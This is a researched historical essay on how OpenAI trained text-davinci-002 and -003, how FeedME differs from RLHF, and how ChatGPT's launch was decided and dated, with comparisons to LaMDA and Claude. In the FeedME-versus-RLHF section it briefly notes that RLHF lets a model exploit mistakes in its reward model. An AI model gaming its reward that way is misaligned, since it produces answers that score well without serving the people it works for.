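OpenAI based text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a model from its Codex line for writing computer code, which it had trained on billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary text. The number in text-davinci-002 suggests a revision of text-davinci-001, however, and OpenAI described the model in its notice as one of the latest versions of GPT-3.

Customers' one clue to how the new model was trained came from OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, where a user noticed that the model knew about events since the start of the Covid pandemic, while text-davinci-001 did not. Someone replying for OpenAI confirmed that the new model had trained on additional data up to June 2021 but declined to give the dataset's size. GPT-3's training text came from 2019 and earlier, so a careful reader could infer that OpenAI had done more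 than teach the old model to follow instructions. The reply did not reveal that the new base was a code model.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by the same method, FeedME, but from different base models, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what FeedME does. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is more informative about training methods, because the method changed and the base model was probably the same.

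Scale AI compared how well these two models classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 was right 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002. It did about as well as text-davinci-002 had with examples, and better than it did itself when given them. GPT-3 had usually done best with examples, and instruction tuning was meant to close the gap between its performance with and without them. On this small test, text-davinci-003 no longer had that gap.

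The new model was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale AI had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in a good result. OpenAI may also have changed the training data as well as the method. According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022), Leike said that the model got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable" than the base model.

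### When the model index appeared

The name GPT-3.5 apparently became public with the model index. On December 6, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI defined GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021. The name therefore refers to a model's original training, not to how OpenAI taught it to follow instructions. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 under GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-001 under GPT-3.

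People who argued about the index in 2025 remembered it as dating from October 2022, but records from the time suggest late November. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* sets out everything its author could find about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, but does not mention the index. That post was probably online by November 23, because another post with that date links to it. A commenter later added that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, and summarized the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

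Scale AI's post about text-davinci-003 referred readers to the index, and VentureBeat (2022) quoted that post on November 30. The index was therefore public by that day, unless Scale AI added the reference later. Because the commenter's summary included text-davinci-003, the version people cite probably went up between November 28 and 30. OpenAI could have posted an earlier version in October, but if so, someone looking for exactly this information had missed it.

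### How FeedME differs from RLHF

FeedME stands for "Feedback Made Easy", according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*. OpenAI collected answers written by people, added model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality, and fine-tuned the base model on both. OpenAI did not publish a formula, but supervised fine-tuning normally minimizes

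$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts $x$ with their approved answers $y$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is again the probability the model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$.

Suppose a labeler rates four answers to one prompt 7, 7, 5 and 2. FeedME trains the model on the two answers rated 7 and discards the others. RLHF trains a reward model on all five pairs of answers with different ratings, so the reward model also learns that the 5 was better than the 2.

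FeedME trains the model to imitate a fixed collection of answers, while PPO trains it on new answers it generates itself. If the reward model scores a style of answer highly, the model can learn to produce more of it, even if no labeler ever saw an example. This lets RLHF improve on its training examples, but also lets it exploit mistakes in the reward model.

FeedME may still have passed on some effects of reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Leike which models had produced the top-rated samples, and he answered, "A mix of previously trained models." He thought very few of the samples, if any, came from base models. He did not say how OpenAI had trained the previously trained models.

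Some of the top-rated samples used to train the API models may have come from models trained with PPO. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the outputs they had people compare came from supervised models, but some came from PPO models. OpenAI trained the API models of January 2022 on the same human feedback data. If the top-rated samples included PPO outputs, text-davinci-001 learned partly by imitating a model trained with RLHF. The same could be true of text-davinci-002, but no record confirms this or rules it out for either model.

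### A behavior blamed on the wrong method

Before OpenAI published the index, outsiders had attributed the models' behavior to the wrong training method. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, originally had "due to RLHF" at the end of its title. It describes how text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer where the base model, davinci, gave many different ones.

When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer to the question, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When the post's author changed words partway through the reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely.

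The author also tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. A moderate increase made little difference, and with larger increases, the output became nonsensical before it became varied. The training had apparently done something more complicated than make the model more confident in general.

RLHF seemed a natural explanation. A model trained to predict text should spread its probability across continuations wherever many are plausible, whereas a model trained to earn a high score benefits from settling on whatever scores best. The author discussed the behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody objected to that attribution. The post also thanks people at OpenAI for useful discussions.

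Then "multiple credible sources" told the author that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The author added a correction to the top of the post, publicized it in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, and apologized for helping to spread the mistake. The observations still stood, but they were now evidence that a model could become this repetitive without going through PPO itself. The author noted that RLHF models behaved similarly, including one from OpenAI's 2020 summarization study that learned to write almost every summary to the same template.

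Another problem was that the post mostly compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, which the index showed was not its base. Some of the differences could therefore have come from the newer training data and the source code, though these would not obviously make a model favor 97 so strongly. Testing code-davinci-002 on all the same prompts would have separated the effects of the base from those of FeedME.

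The confusion extended beyond one forum. On November 18, 2022, Scale AI's write-up of a talk by Long Ouyang described InstructGPT to a general audience as a product of RLHF. That was correct for the models in the paper, but a reader who then chose the newest InstructGPT model in the API would have got text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF.

### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

Critics argue that for ten months OpenAI let people falsely believe that API customers were getting models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the January announcement, OpenAI wrote that "our core technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback" and that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. It also said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, and cited its earlier papers on human preferences. Anyone who put these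 statements together would conclude that the API models were trained with RLHF. In the 2025 argument, one critic challenged others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the index appeared.

Defenders reply that OpenAI never explicitly said the API models were the ones in the paper. In a footnote to the sentence announcing the new default models, OpenAI described the method as "similar but slightly different" and promised details in a forthcoming publication. Individual OpenAI researchers also corrected the mistake in public, although the example cited, a tweet by Leike, came after the index.

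The defenders are right about the wording, but the footnote was a poor disclosure. It said that the method was different but not that it left out PPO, the step that makes the paper's method reinforcement learning. "Slightly different" is much harder to defend than "similar", which is reasonable because both methods use people's judgments to decide which outputs a model should produce more often.

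The test results in the announcement also matched the paper's results for models trained with PPO, so customers had no published measure of the quality of the models they received. None of this establishes that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, since it could have hidden the difference completely by leaving out the footnote.

Some researchers had avoided the problem by not using the models. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) explains that its experiments used the original davinci because the "Instruct Series", then in beta, had no paper or technical documentation. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the models had already been trained on the kind of task being tested, and OpenAI could change the training at any time.

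### Two dates for reaching a product

Instruction tuning first appeared in a product in January 2021, when OpenAI released its first instruction-following model in beta. The published RLHF method followed about 22 months later with text-davinci-003, released on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT. This is only the earliest documented date, since OpenAI may have given some customers a PPO-trained model before then. Leike called text-davinci-003 largely equivalent but not identical to the paper's InstructGPT models, and it had a newer base model.

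OpenAI published the PPO method on January 27, 2022, and first put it into general use 305 days later with text-davinci-003. If the default models of January 27 had been trained with PPO, there would have been no delay.

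## ChatGPT: the launch date and the recollections of those who built it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two days after it released text-davinci-003. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) is dated November 30, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted "today we launched ChatGPT" on Twitter that day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Altman's thread on its third anniversary. People who worked on the chatbot do not dispute the launch date, though they disagree about other parts of its history.

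OpenAI has since edited the announcement. It now begins with a note that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially", and its link goes to a different web address from the one Altman posted. But the description of the model is probably original, because AIwire used nearly the same wording in a report on December 6, 2022.

### How ChatGPT's training data differed from InstructGPT's

OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT using the same methods as InstructGPT, "but with slight differences in the data collection ...". For supervised fine-tuning, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could see a model's suggestions as they wrote. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue and mixed it with these conversations, so ChatGPT also learned from prompts that API customers had sent to earlier models.

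OpenAI then collected rankings to train a reward model. Trainers talked with the chatbot, and OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It used the reward model to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times. The trainers needed a working chatbot to talk to, so OpenAI must have had one for at least as long as those rounds took, but it did not publish their dates.

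One of OpenAI's samples compares InstructGPT and ChatGPT on a question with the false premise that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then imagined the visit anyway. The comparison is only an illustration, because OpenAI chose the sample itself and did not say which InstructGPT model it used.

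John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that dialogue had made the labelers' job easier. He said that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is a vague task, but that people already had a sense of how a helpful robot should behave. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), he said that ChatGPT's scores on standard tests were not very different from those of earlier models, but that people found it easier to use.

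OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's base model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which "finished training in early 2022". Schulman also remembered training ending at the beginning of that year. OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which was built on a GPT-3.5 model, on March 15. The training of ChatGPT's base model had therefore probably ended by then, unless ChatGPT used a later model in the series.

### Who described the work, and when

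Almost everything else known about ChatGPT's development comes from recollections. Roose (2023) reported on the launch decision two months after the launch, in the New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Forbes published an account the same month that quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Heaven of MIT Technology Review interviewed Schulman, Jan Leike, the scientist Liam Fedus, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy.

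Fedus recalled the launch again in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), along with the researcher Christina Kim, ChatGPT's head of product Nick Turley and its engineering lead Sulman Choudhry. Altman gave a short account in his blog post *Reflections* (2025). The journalist Karen Hao also described the decision in her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

| Account | Date | Main source | What it adds about timing |
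|---|---|---|---|
| Roose | February 3, 2023 | Newspaper reporting | In mid-November, staff learned that they had two weeks |
| Forbes | February 2023 | Magazine reporting | OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the fall and revived it in November |
| Heaven | March 3, 2023 | Schulman, Leike, Fedus, Agarwal | Testers used earlier versions for "a few months" |
| Patel | May 15, 2024 | Schulman | Chat work followed WebGPT and took most of 2022 |
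| The Verge | December 12, 2024 | Fedus, Kim, Turley, Choudhry | The origin was in December 2021; the final decision came two weeks before the end of November |
| Altman | January 2025 | Altman | The project had a temporary name in 2022 |
| Hao | 2025 | Book reporting | The decision came about two weeks before launch |

### From WebGPT to a chat assistant

The Verge traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers to questions, and says ChatGPT was "effectively born" in December 2021. OpenAI made WebGPT public that month, but the research behind it was older, and work on a chat assistant may have started before or after that date.

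Schulman had worked on WebGPT himself. He told Patel that after the first version it was clear the next one should be conversational. People who ask a question usually want to ask another, and sometimes the system needs to ask what they mean. (ChatGPT rarely did so at launch. OpenAI listed among its limitations that it usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant.)

The two accounts conflict on whether WebGPT was conversational from the start. The Verge reports that its "conversational interface" inspired the team, while Schulman's account implies that the first WebGPT did not have one. His account is more credible on this point because he worked on both systems, and the sentence in The Verge is a reporter's summary. Neither account gives the month when chat work began. Schulman said the team built the assistant on GPT-3.5, so that stage of the work probably started in early 2022.

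The assistant could browse the web at first. According to Schulman, the team later focused less on this feature because the model already contained so much information.

Altman gives a different origin. He recalled that OpenAI saw how much developers enjoyed talking to the model in the API's Playground and decided to build a demonstration around that experience. OpenAI's researchers were building a chatbot because of their work on WebGPT, and Altman's account could explain why its managers thought one was worth showing to the public. But Altman is the only source for the Playground story, and Schulman did not mention it when Patel asked him for the whole history.

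### When a usable chatbot existed

According to The Verge, OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference in 2022, but it attracted almost no attention. The conference was in late May, so OpenAI probably had a presentable chatbot six months before ChatGPT's launch. That chatbot may not have been an early version of ChatGPT, though. A recording of the demonstration would be better evidence than anyone's memory of it.

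The team also shared a prototype with about 50 friends and family members, and Turley emailed each of them every day. Fedus thought about 10% had used it daily, or about five people. Kim remembered two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

Opinions of this test seem to have changed over time. In March 2023, Fedus told Heaven that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy the chatbot. The Verge later reported that the low use had raised doubts, and that the team only afterward saw the few devoted users as a promising sign. Brockman told Forbes, as quoted by Willison, "None of us were that enamored by it".

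Schulman is the only source for the length of the test. He told Heaven it had lasted "a few months" and told Patel that friends and family had used the chatbot "for a while". If he meant two to four months, the test began between the end of July and the end of September 2022.

The model OpenAI launched was probably newer than the ones most testers had tried. Schulman told Heaven that the testers had used "earlier versions". He told Patel that GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, finished training in August, and that the chat team combined its own data with the instruction data afterwards. OpenAI's announcement describes the same combination. If Schulman remembered the order correctly, OpenAI trained the launched model between August and November.

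Unlike the private betas of GPT-3 and the first instruction-following model, this test should not count as a release, because the testers were a small group the team already knew.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and has sold a subscription to it since February 2023. Dating ChatGPT by its first sales would therefore put it in 2023 rather than 2022.

### The decision in mid-November

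According to Roose, an executive told OpenAI's staff in mid-November that they had two weeks to release a free chatbot. The Verge reports that Schulman made the final decision with two weeks left in the month, and Hao also dates the decision to about two weeks before the launch. All three accounts imply a date around November 16.

Roose's account is the most valuable because he wrote it within three months of the event. The Verge adds two named witnesses, Fedus and Kim, but it cites the New York Times report, so its interviewees may have had the Times's version in mind.

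OpenAI had good reasons to wait. GPT-4 was nearly ready, and the company planned to release it in early 2023, so the announcement confused some employees. Kim and Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted a more polished product. Other companies' chatbots had failed, and Facebook had released Galactica and taken it offline in mid-November after it produced false research. If the team discussed Galactica's failure before deciding, the debate continued until shortly before the launch.

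Accounts of the weeks before the launch conflict. Forbes reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the fall to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. The Verge reported that the team considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping the chatbot general.

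These may be two descriptions of the same episode, one of which leaves out the pause. Schulman himself told Patel that people "forgot about chat for a little while", but he attributed this instead to everyone's excitement about the first instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4, which were too unreliable to release. A pause in the late summer or early fall is therefore likely, but its cause is uncertain.

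The two weeks cover only the time between the decision and the launch. Kim told The Verge that much of the system already existed, but the name probably dates from those two weeks. In mid-November, the executive in Roose's account still called the chatbot "Chat with GPT-3.5". Altman and The Verge give the same working title, and Turley remembered shortening it in a split-second decision.

Fedus and Kim also say Schulman had the deciding vote, with Altman on his side. Schulman told Patel only that "we were thinking about doing a public release", and did not claim to have made the decision. Roose does not name the executive who told the staff. The decision can be dated more safely than it can be credited to one person.

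The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the remaining time looking for safety problems, because nobody had yet tested the system for security weaknesses. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model. But a November 2023 Atlantic article that Hao co-wrote, quoted in Willison (2023), reports that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Leike was probably exaggerating, although some people may have tested the model without knowing when it would come out.

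Accounts differ even on how many users the staff predicted. According to The Atlantic, the highest bet in a staff pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The Verge describes a Slack poll in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, but someone suggested a million. These may have been separate contests, or someone may have misremembered the million-user guess after ChatGPT passed that number in five days.

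### Competition or feedback from users

Hao connects the decision to rumors that Anthropic was preparing a chatbot. Business Insider's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* gives the same explanation, but may depend on the same reporting. The Verge, citing The New York Times, reports more generally that some team members feared competitors would launch first. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of an article from 2025, says Altman wanted to beat competitors and to see how people used the chatbot.

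The people who spoke under their own names put more weight on learning from users. Fedus and Kim said that Schulman and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. Schulman told Heaven, "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it." He also said that, in limited tests, ChatGPT had seemed a bit more factual and safer than models already in public use. In its announcement, OpenAI gave feedback as the purpose of the release. Employees also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because it makes the company look better than a race against a rival would.

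An email from the time shows that Altman did think about releases in competitive terms. On October 1, 2022, 60 days before the launch, he wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it "soon, before Stability or someone else does", and thought the release would make it harder for new efforts to get funded. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison reproduced it in July 2026.

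The email concerned a different model and mentioned a different company, so it does not confirm the story about Anthropic. None of the employees quoted by Heaven or The Verge cites Anthropic as a reason for the launch. Competition very probably affected the timing, but the evidence for this rumor comes from Hao's reporting and perhaps from articles based on it. OpenAI could also have wanted both to be first and to get feedback, and a quick release served both purposes.

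### What the board knew

Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). When an interviewer raised this with Altman, he answered, "I disagree with her recollection of events" (SHOOTonline).

The dispute came up again in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Toner repeated her account in a video deposition played in court on May 6 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She said she had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to courtroom coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026).

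Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board" had expressed "extreme concern" that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". Robertson and colleagues report that she was complaining about the lack of advance notice, so the board must have objected after the launch. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) instead presents this as turmoil during OpenAI's preparations for the release, which would mean that the directors knew about it beforehand. "Entire board" cannot be literally true, because Altman was a director.

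Toner's statements in 2024 and 2026 are both one person's recollection. Zilis supports Toner's account, but Zilis works for one of Musk's companies, is the mother of four of his children and testified for his side. In his reply, Altman did not give a competing account of when the directors heard. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict does not settle this point because the case was about whether the company had betrayed its original mission.

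If Toner and Zilis are right, the board's minutes from before November 30 will not show when OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT. Staff messages from mid-November would be more useful.

### Was ChatGPT two-year-old technology?

Agarwal told Heaven that people at OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a research preview, which Heaven explains as a more polished version of "a two-year-old technology". That phrase is Heaven's paraphrase, so Agarwal may not have used those words. Based on the documented dates, "two-year-old" fits some parts of ChatGPT much better than others.

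| Part of ChatGPT's history | Earliest documented date | Age at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | 30 months |
| SFT, a reward model and PPO used together, for summarization | September 2020 | 26 to 27 months |
| An instruction-following model in outside use | January 2021 | 22 to 23 months |
| WebGPT | December 2021 | 11 to 12 months |
| RLHF for general requests | January 27, 2022 | 10 months |
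| GPT-3.5 base model | Early 2022 | At most 11 months |
| A chat assistant built on GPT-3.5 | 2022, month unknown | Less than 11 months |

The description fits best if "technology" means a GPT model that follows written requests, because OpenAI's customers had been using one for almost two years. But that first model was trained without reinforcement learning and used an older base model. The full training method was also about two years old, but only for summarizing text. ChatGPT's base model was less than a year old, so the phrase does not imply that OpenAI had something like ChatGPT ready in late 2020.

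Leike was more specific, telling Heaven that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. If he meant models based on GPT-3.5, the documented gap is 260 days, or eight and a half months, from the release of text-davinci-002. The InstructGPT models that OpenAI made the default in January 2022 had been available for ten months, which is closer to his estimate, but they were based on GPT-3.

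Heaven's article confuses these two groups of models by describing the InstructGPT release of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5. The mistake may have come from Fedus, who said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT started from the same language model. That was true of text-davinci-002 and probably of text-davinci-003. Schulman seems to have had text-davinci-003 in mind when he told Patel about another model trained with reinforcement learning and released "a little before ChatGPT". He thought that adding a chat interface to it would have produced something "decently close" to ChatGPT, though less accurate about facts and its own limits. So on November 28, 2022, two days before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's API customers had access to most of the capabilities that would surprise the public.

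## How long each step took and which steps depended on others

OpenAI launched ChatGPT 916 days after it submitted the GPT-3 preprint. The table lists the main milestones in that period, along with two chat assistants that their makers held back, Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's Claude. The "earliest documented date" is the earliest date by which records show that a system was working. The "public date" is the date of the paper, announcement or launch that histories usually cite.

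| Milestone | Earliest documented date | Public date | Kind of record | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 28, 2020 | May 28, 2020 | arXiv timestamp | Training ended earlier, perhaps by March or April |
| OpenAI's first instruction-following model | January 2021 | January 27, 2022, when OpenAI disclosed the month | Company statement | Day unknown; training ended after June 11, 2020 |
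| LaMDA | May 18, 2021 | May 18, 2021 | Company announcement, dated by the press | Google had a working model earlier |
| FLAN | September 3, 2021 | September 3, 2021 | arXiv timestamp | Start of work unknown |
| T0 | October 5, 2021 | October 15, 2021 | Conference deadline, arXiv timestamp | Training probably began in April 2021 or later |
| InstructGPT models in the paper | January 27, 2022 | January 27, 2022 | Company announcement | OpenAI trained them at some point in the preceding year |
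| Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | Company statement | A later account gives summer 2022 |
| ChatGPT | Late July to late September 2022 | November 30, 2022 | Recollections, dated announcement | Private testing lasted "a few months" |

By public dates, 463 days passed between GPT-3 and FLAN, 42 between FLAN and T0, 104 between T0 and the InstructGPT announcement, and 307 between that announcement and ChatGPT. If these were successive steps, the gaps would suggest that instruction tuning took 15 months to get started and that three groups then produced versions of it in under five months.

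OpenAI's first instruction-following model moves ahead of both FLAN and T0 when the models are ordered by their earliest documented dates. Customers had it in January 2021, 218 to 248 days after the GPT-3 preprint and 215 to 245 days before FLAN's (the ranges cover the whole month). That was almost two years before ChatGPT and about a quarter of the way through the 916 days between the GPT-3 preprint and ChatGPT's release. The FLAN preprint came about halfway through.

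This is only an order of documented existence, because the start of work on FLAN is undated.

### Why the gaps are not project lengths

The gap between two papers equals the length of the second project only if the second team started work on the day the first paper appeared. Otherwise

$$\text{gap} = \text{length of the second project} - \text{head start}$$

where the head start is how long the second team had already been working when the first paper came out.

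If work on T0 began in mid-April 2021, it took about 183 days to produce the preprint. About 141 of those days had passed when FLAN appeared, so the T0 preprint came out only 42 days after FLAN. The overlap is longer for InstructGPT if OpenAI began that project on June 11, 2020, the day it launched the API. In that case the work took 595 days, and 491 of them had passed when the T0 preprint came out, leaving 104.

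Both starting dates are rough estimates. Moving either one by a month changes the length of the project by a month but doesn't change the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show how long the work took.

A gap can also be longer than the project that ends it. Wei and colleagues could have started FLAN many months after GPT-3 came out. They don't give a starting date, so the project could have been either shorter or longer than the 463-day gap.

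### Which systems needed which

A later system clearly depended on an earlier one if its makers used the earlier system's parameters, its training data or text from its users. By this test, each of OpenAI's models after GPT-3 depended on the one before it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to make the January 2021 model, whose users supplied most of the prompts for InstructGPT. OpenAI then reused the InstructGPT data to train ChatGPT from a newer base model.

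FLAN and T0 are not part of this chain. Both teams started from Google's base models and used GPT-3 only for comparison, and OpenAI later used their datasets for comparison too. Without FLAN and T0, the InstructGPT paper would have lacked an informative comparison, but OpenAI could still have built the model. Someone at OpenAI may have picked up an idea from either paper, and that would be hard to trace, but customers had already been using the first model for at least seven months when the papers appeared.

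The 42-day and 104-day gaps therefore separate projects that mostly ran side by side. The intervals within OpenAI's chain are closer to being the lengths of real steps:

| Step | Days | Share of the 916 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 preprint to first instruction-following beta | 218 to 248 | 24% to 27% |
| Beta to InstructGPT announcement | 361 to 391 | 39% to 43% |
| InstructGPT announcement to ChatGPT | 307 | 34% |

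Even these steps overlapped somewhat. OpenAI had made WebGPT, the question-answering system that led its researchers toward chat, before it announced InstructGPT.

InstructGPT also depended on the company's older research on human feedback, which took longer than its leaders had planned. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled trying the method on a language model in mid-2017, using an older type of network than GPT-3's. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but the team didn't complete its first project until 2019, publishing the preprint that September.

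Christiano wrote that the team then refined the method in a second paper until it seemed ready for production, and that some members began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe. The summarization study and InstructGPT share some authors, which is consistent with his account. The human feedback research therefore ran alongside the work on larger models for about three years before OpenAI combined the two in a product for general requests.

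### What filled the last 307 days

OpenAI can't have spent much of the time between announcing InstructGPT and releasing ChatGPT on inventing a training method, since it described ChatGPT's method as the same as InstructGPT's, with slight differences in data collection. The team also didn't have to wait long for a base model, because GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022. Schulman told Patel that the team soon noticed how good the new assistant was at helping with code.

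Collecting data probably took much more of the time. OpenAI has not published dates for the rounds of conversation and ranking, but the start of the private test roughly divides the interval. If the test began between the end of July and the end of September, 185 to 246 days passed before the chatbot was good enough to give to friends and family, and another 61 to 122 days passed before the launch.

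If the chatbot became usable when the test started, OpenAI spent at most the second period simply waiting. The wait was probably shorter, because Schulman's account implies that the team was still training the launched model after August. It could have been longer if the chatbot that OpenAI reportedly demonstrated in May was an early ChatGPT.

Four unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. They also said that some employees were working on a "super-assistant" while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. According to the report, which Inside Retail carried in June 2026, Altman heard rumors of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and ordered staff to release a product as fast as possible.

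The Reuters account makes the rumor a more likely trigger than Hao's book alone suggested, although Reuters and Hao may have spoken to the same people. If OpenAI had waited until March, the last interval would have been 398 to 428 days. The three or four months it saved are only a rough estimate of how much the rivalry mattered, because the company had only considered that date.

Once managers made the launch a priority in mid-November, the team finished the remaining work in two weeks, so by then the timing depended mainly on the managers' decision. Earlier in the year it depended on the development work, because OpenAI had no chat assistant built on GPT-3.5 when it announced InstructGPT.

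### Assistants that stayed inside their companies

Google announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) on May 18, 2021, the date of a report by SiliconANGLE (2021). That was 108 days before the FLAN preprint and 561 days before ChatGPT. On its India blog, Google (2021) wrote that it looked forward to adding conversation features to Assistant, Search and Workspace and was exploring how to offer them to developers. According to 9to5Google, no Google products used LaMDA at the time.

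LaMDA is good evidence that a large company could have a fluent chat model and keep it out of its products, but weaker evidence that Google had something like ChatGPT in 2021. Google explained in *LaMDA* that it had trained the model on dialogue and that further training could make its replies more sensible and specific. For example, a good reply to someone who mentions taking up the guitar would be "How exciting! My mom has a vintage Martin that she loves to play."

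The reply doesn't help anyone learn the guitar and mentions a mother the chatbot doesn't have, though a friend might well answer that way. Google wrote that it was also looking for ways to make LaMDA's answers correct as well as compelling. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were very good at chat but seemed better suited to entertainment, such as playing a character, than to practical work like restructuring a user's code.

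By September 2021, Google had trained one model for conversation and another, FLAN, to follow instructions, from closely related bases. Combining the two would have been an obvious next step toward a general assistant, but FLAN's base model was weaker than GPT-3 on some tests, and much of ChatGPT's training data came from people's requests to a product Google did not have. Google also cited bias, false information and misuse among its reasons for caution. It is unclear from its announcement whether these concerns or the model's limits did more to delay a release.

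Claude is a closer comparison because Anthropic built it as a general assistant and many of the company's founders had worked on GPT-3. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If spring means March to May, Anthropic had a version of Claude six to nine months before ChatGPT's launch.

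Later accounts give different dates. Perrigo (2024), in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, wrote that Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, "some three months" before ChatGPT, which points to late August. The Reuters report, citing Anthropic, puts the training in "early 2022". The company's own date is the best of the three because it comes from the earliest account and from the people who trained the model. Perrigo may also be right if Anthropic trained a first version in the spring and a much better one by August.

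Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company feared starting an arms race. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he estimated that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision, and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in the consumer market because of it. He has a stake in this account, which makes his company look both early and responsible. Still, Anthropic put the training date in writing in March 2023, the month it launched Claude, and many employees would have known if it was wrong.

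Amodei's estimate is plausible if the alternative was a release in the late summer of 2022. But if the Reuters account is right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT sooner because of rumors about Claude, which Anthropic had not yet released. Keeping Claude private may have delayed the race by only a few months.

The two cases suggest that chat assistants existed well before the public could use one. By the middle of 2022, a company with a strong base model and people who knew the training methods could build such an assistant. Anthropic did so with a staff of about 50. Neither case shows that OpenAI could have launched ChatGPT earlier that year, because a model that impresses its makers may still be unfit for public release.

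### Did RLHF research bring ChatGPT forward?

Christiano published his post on January 25, 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI had argued that RLHF research made language models more profitable and so hastened a dangerous race. Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, disagreed. He wrote that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitating good answers worked nearly as well.

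In the discussion that followed, Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only with supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had designed the chatbot for ordinary users and made it easy to try. In his view, people had also not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so a convenient chatbot would have surprised the public whenever it was released. He thought earlier chatbots had been disappointing mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

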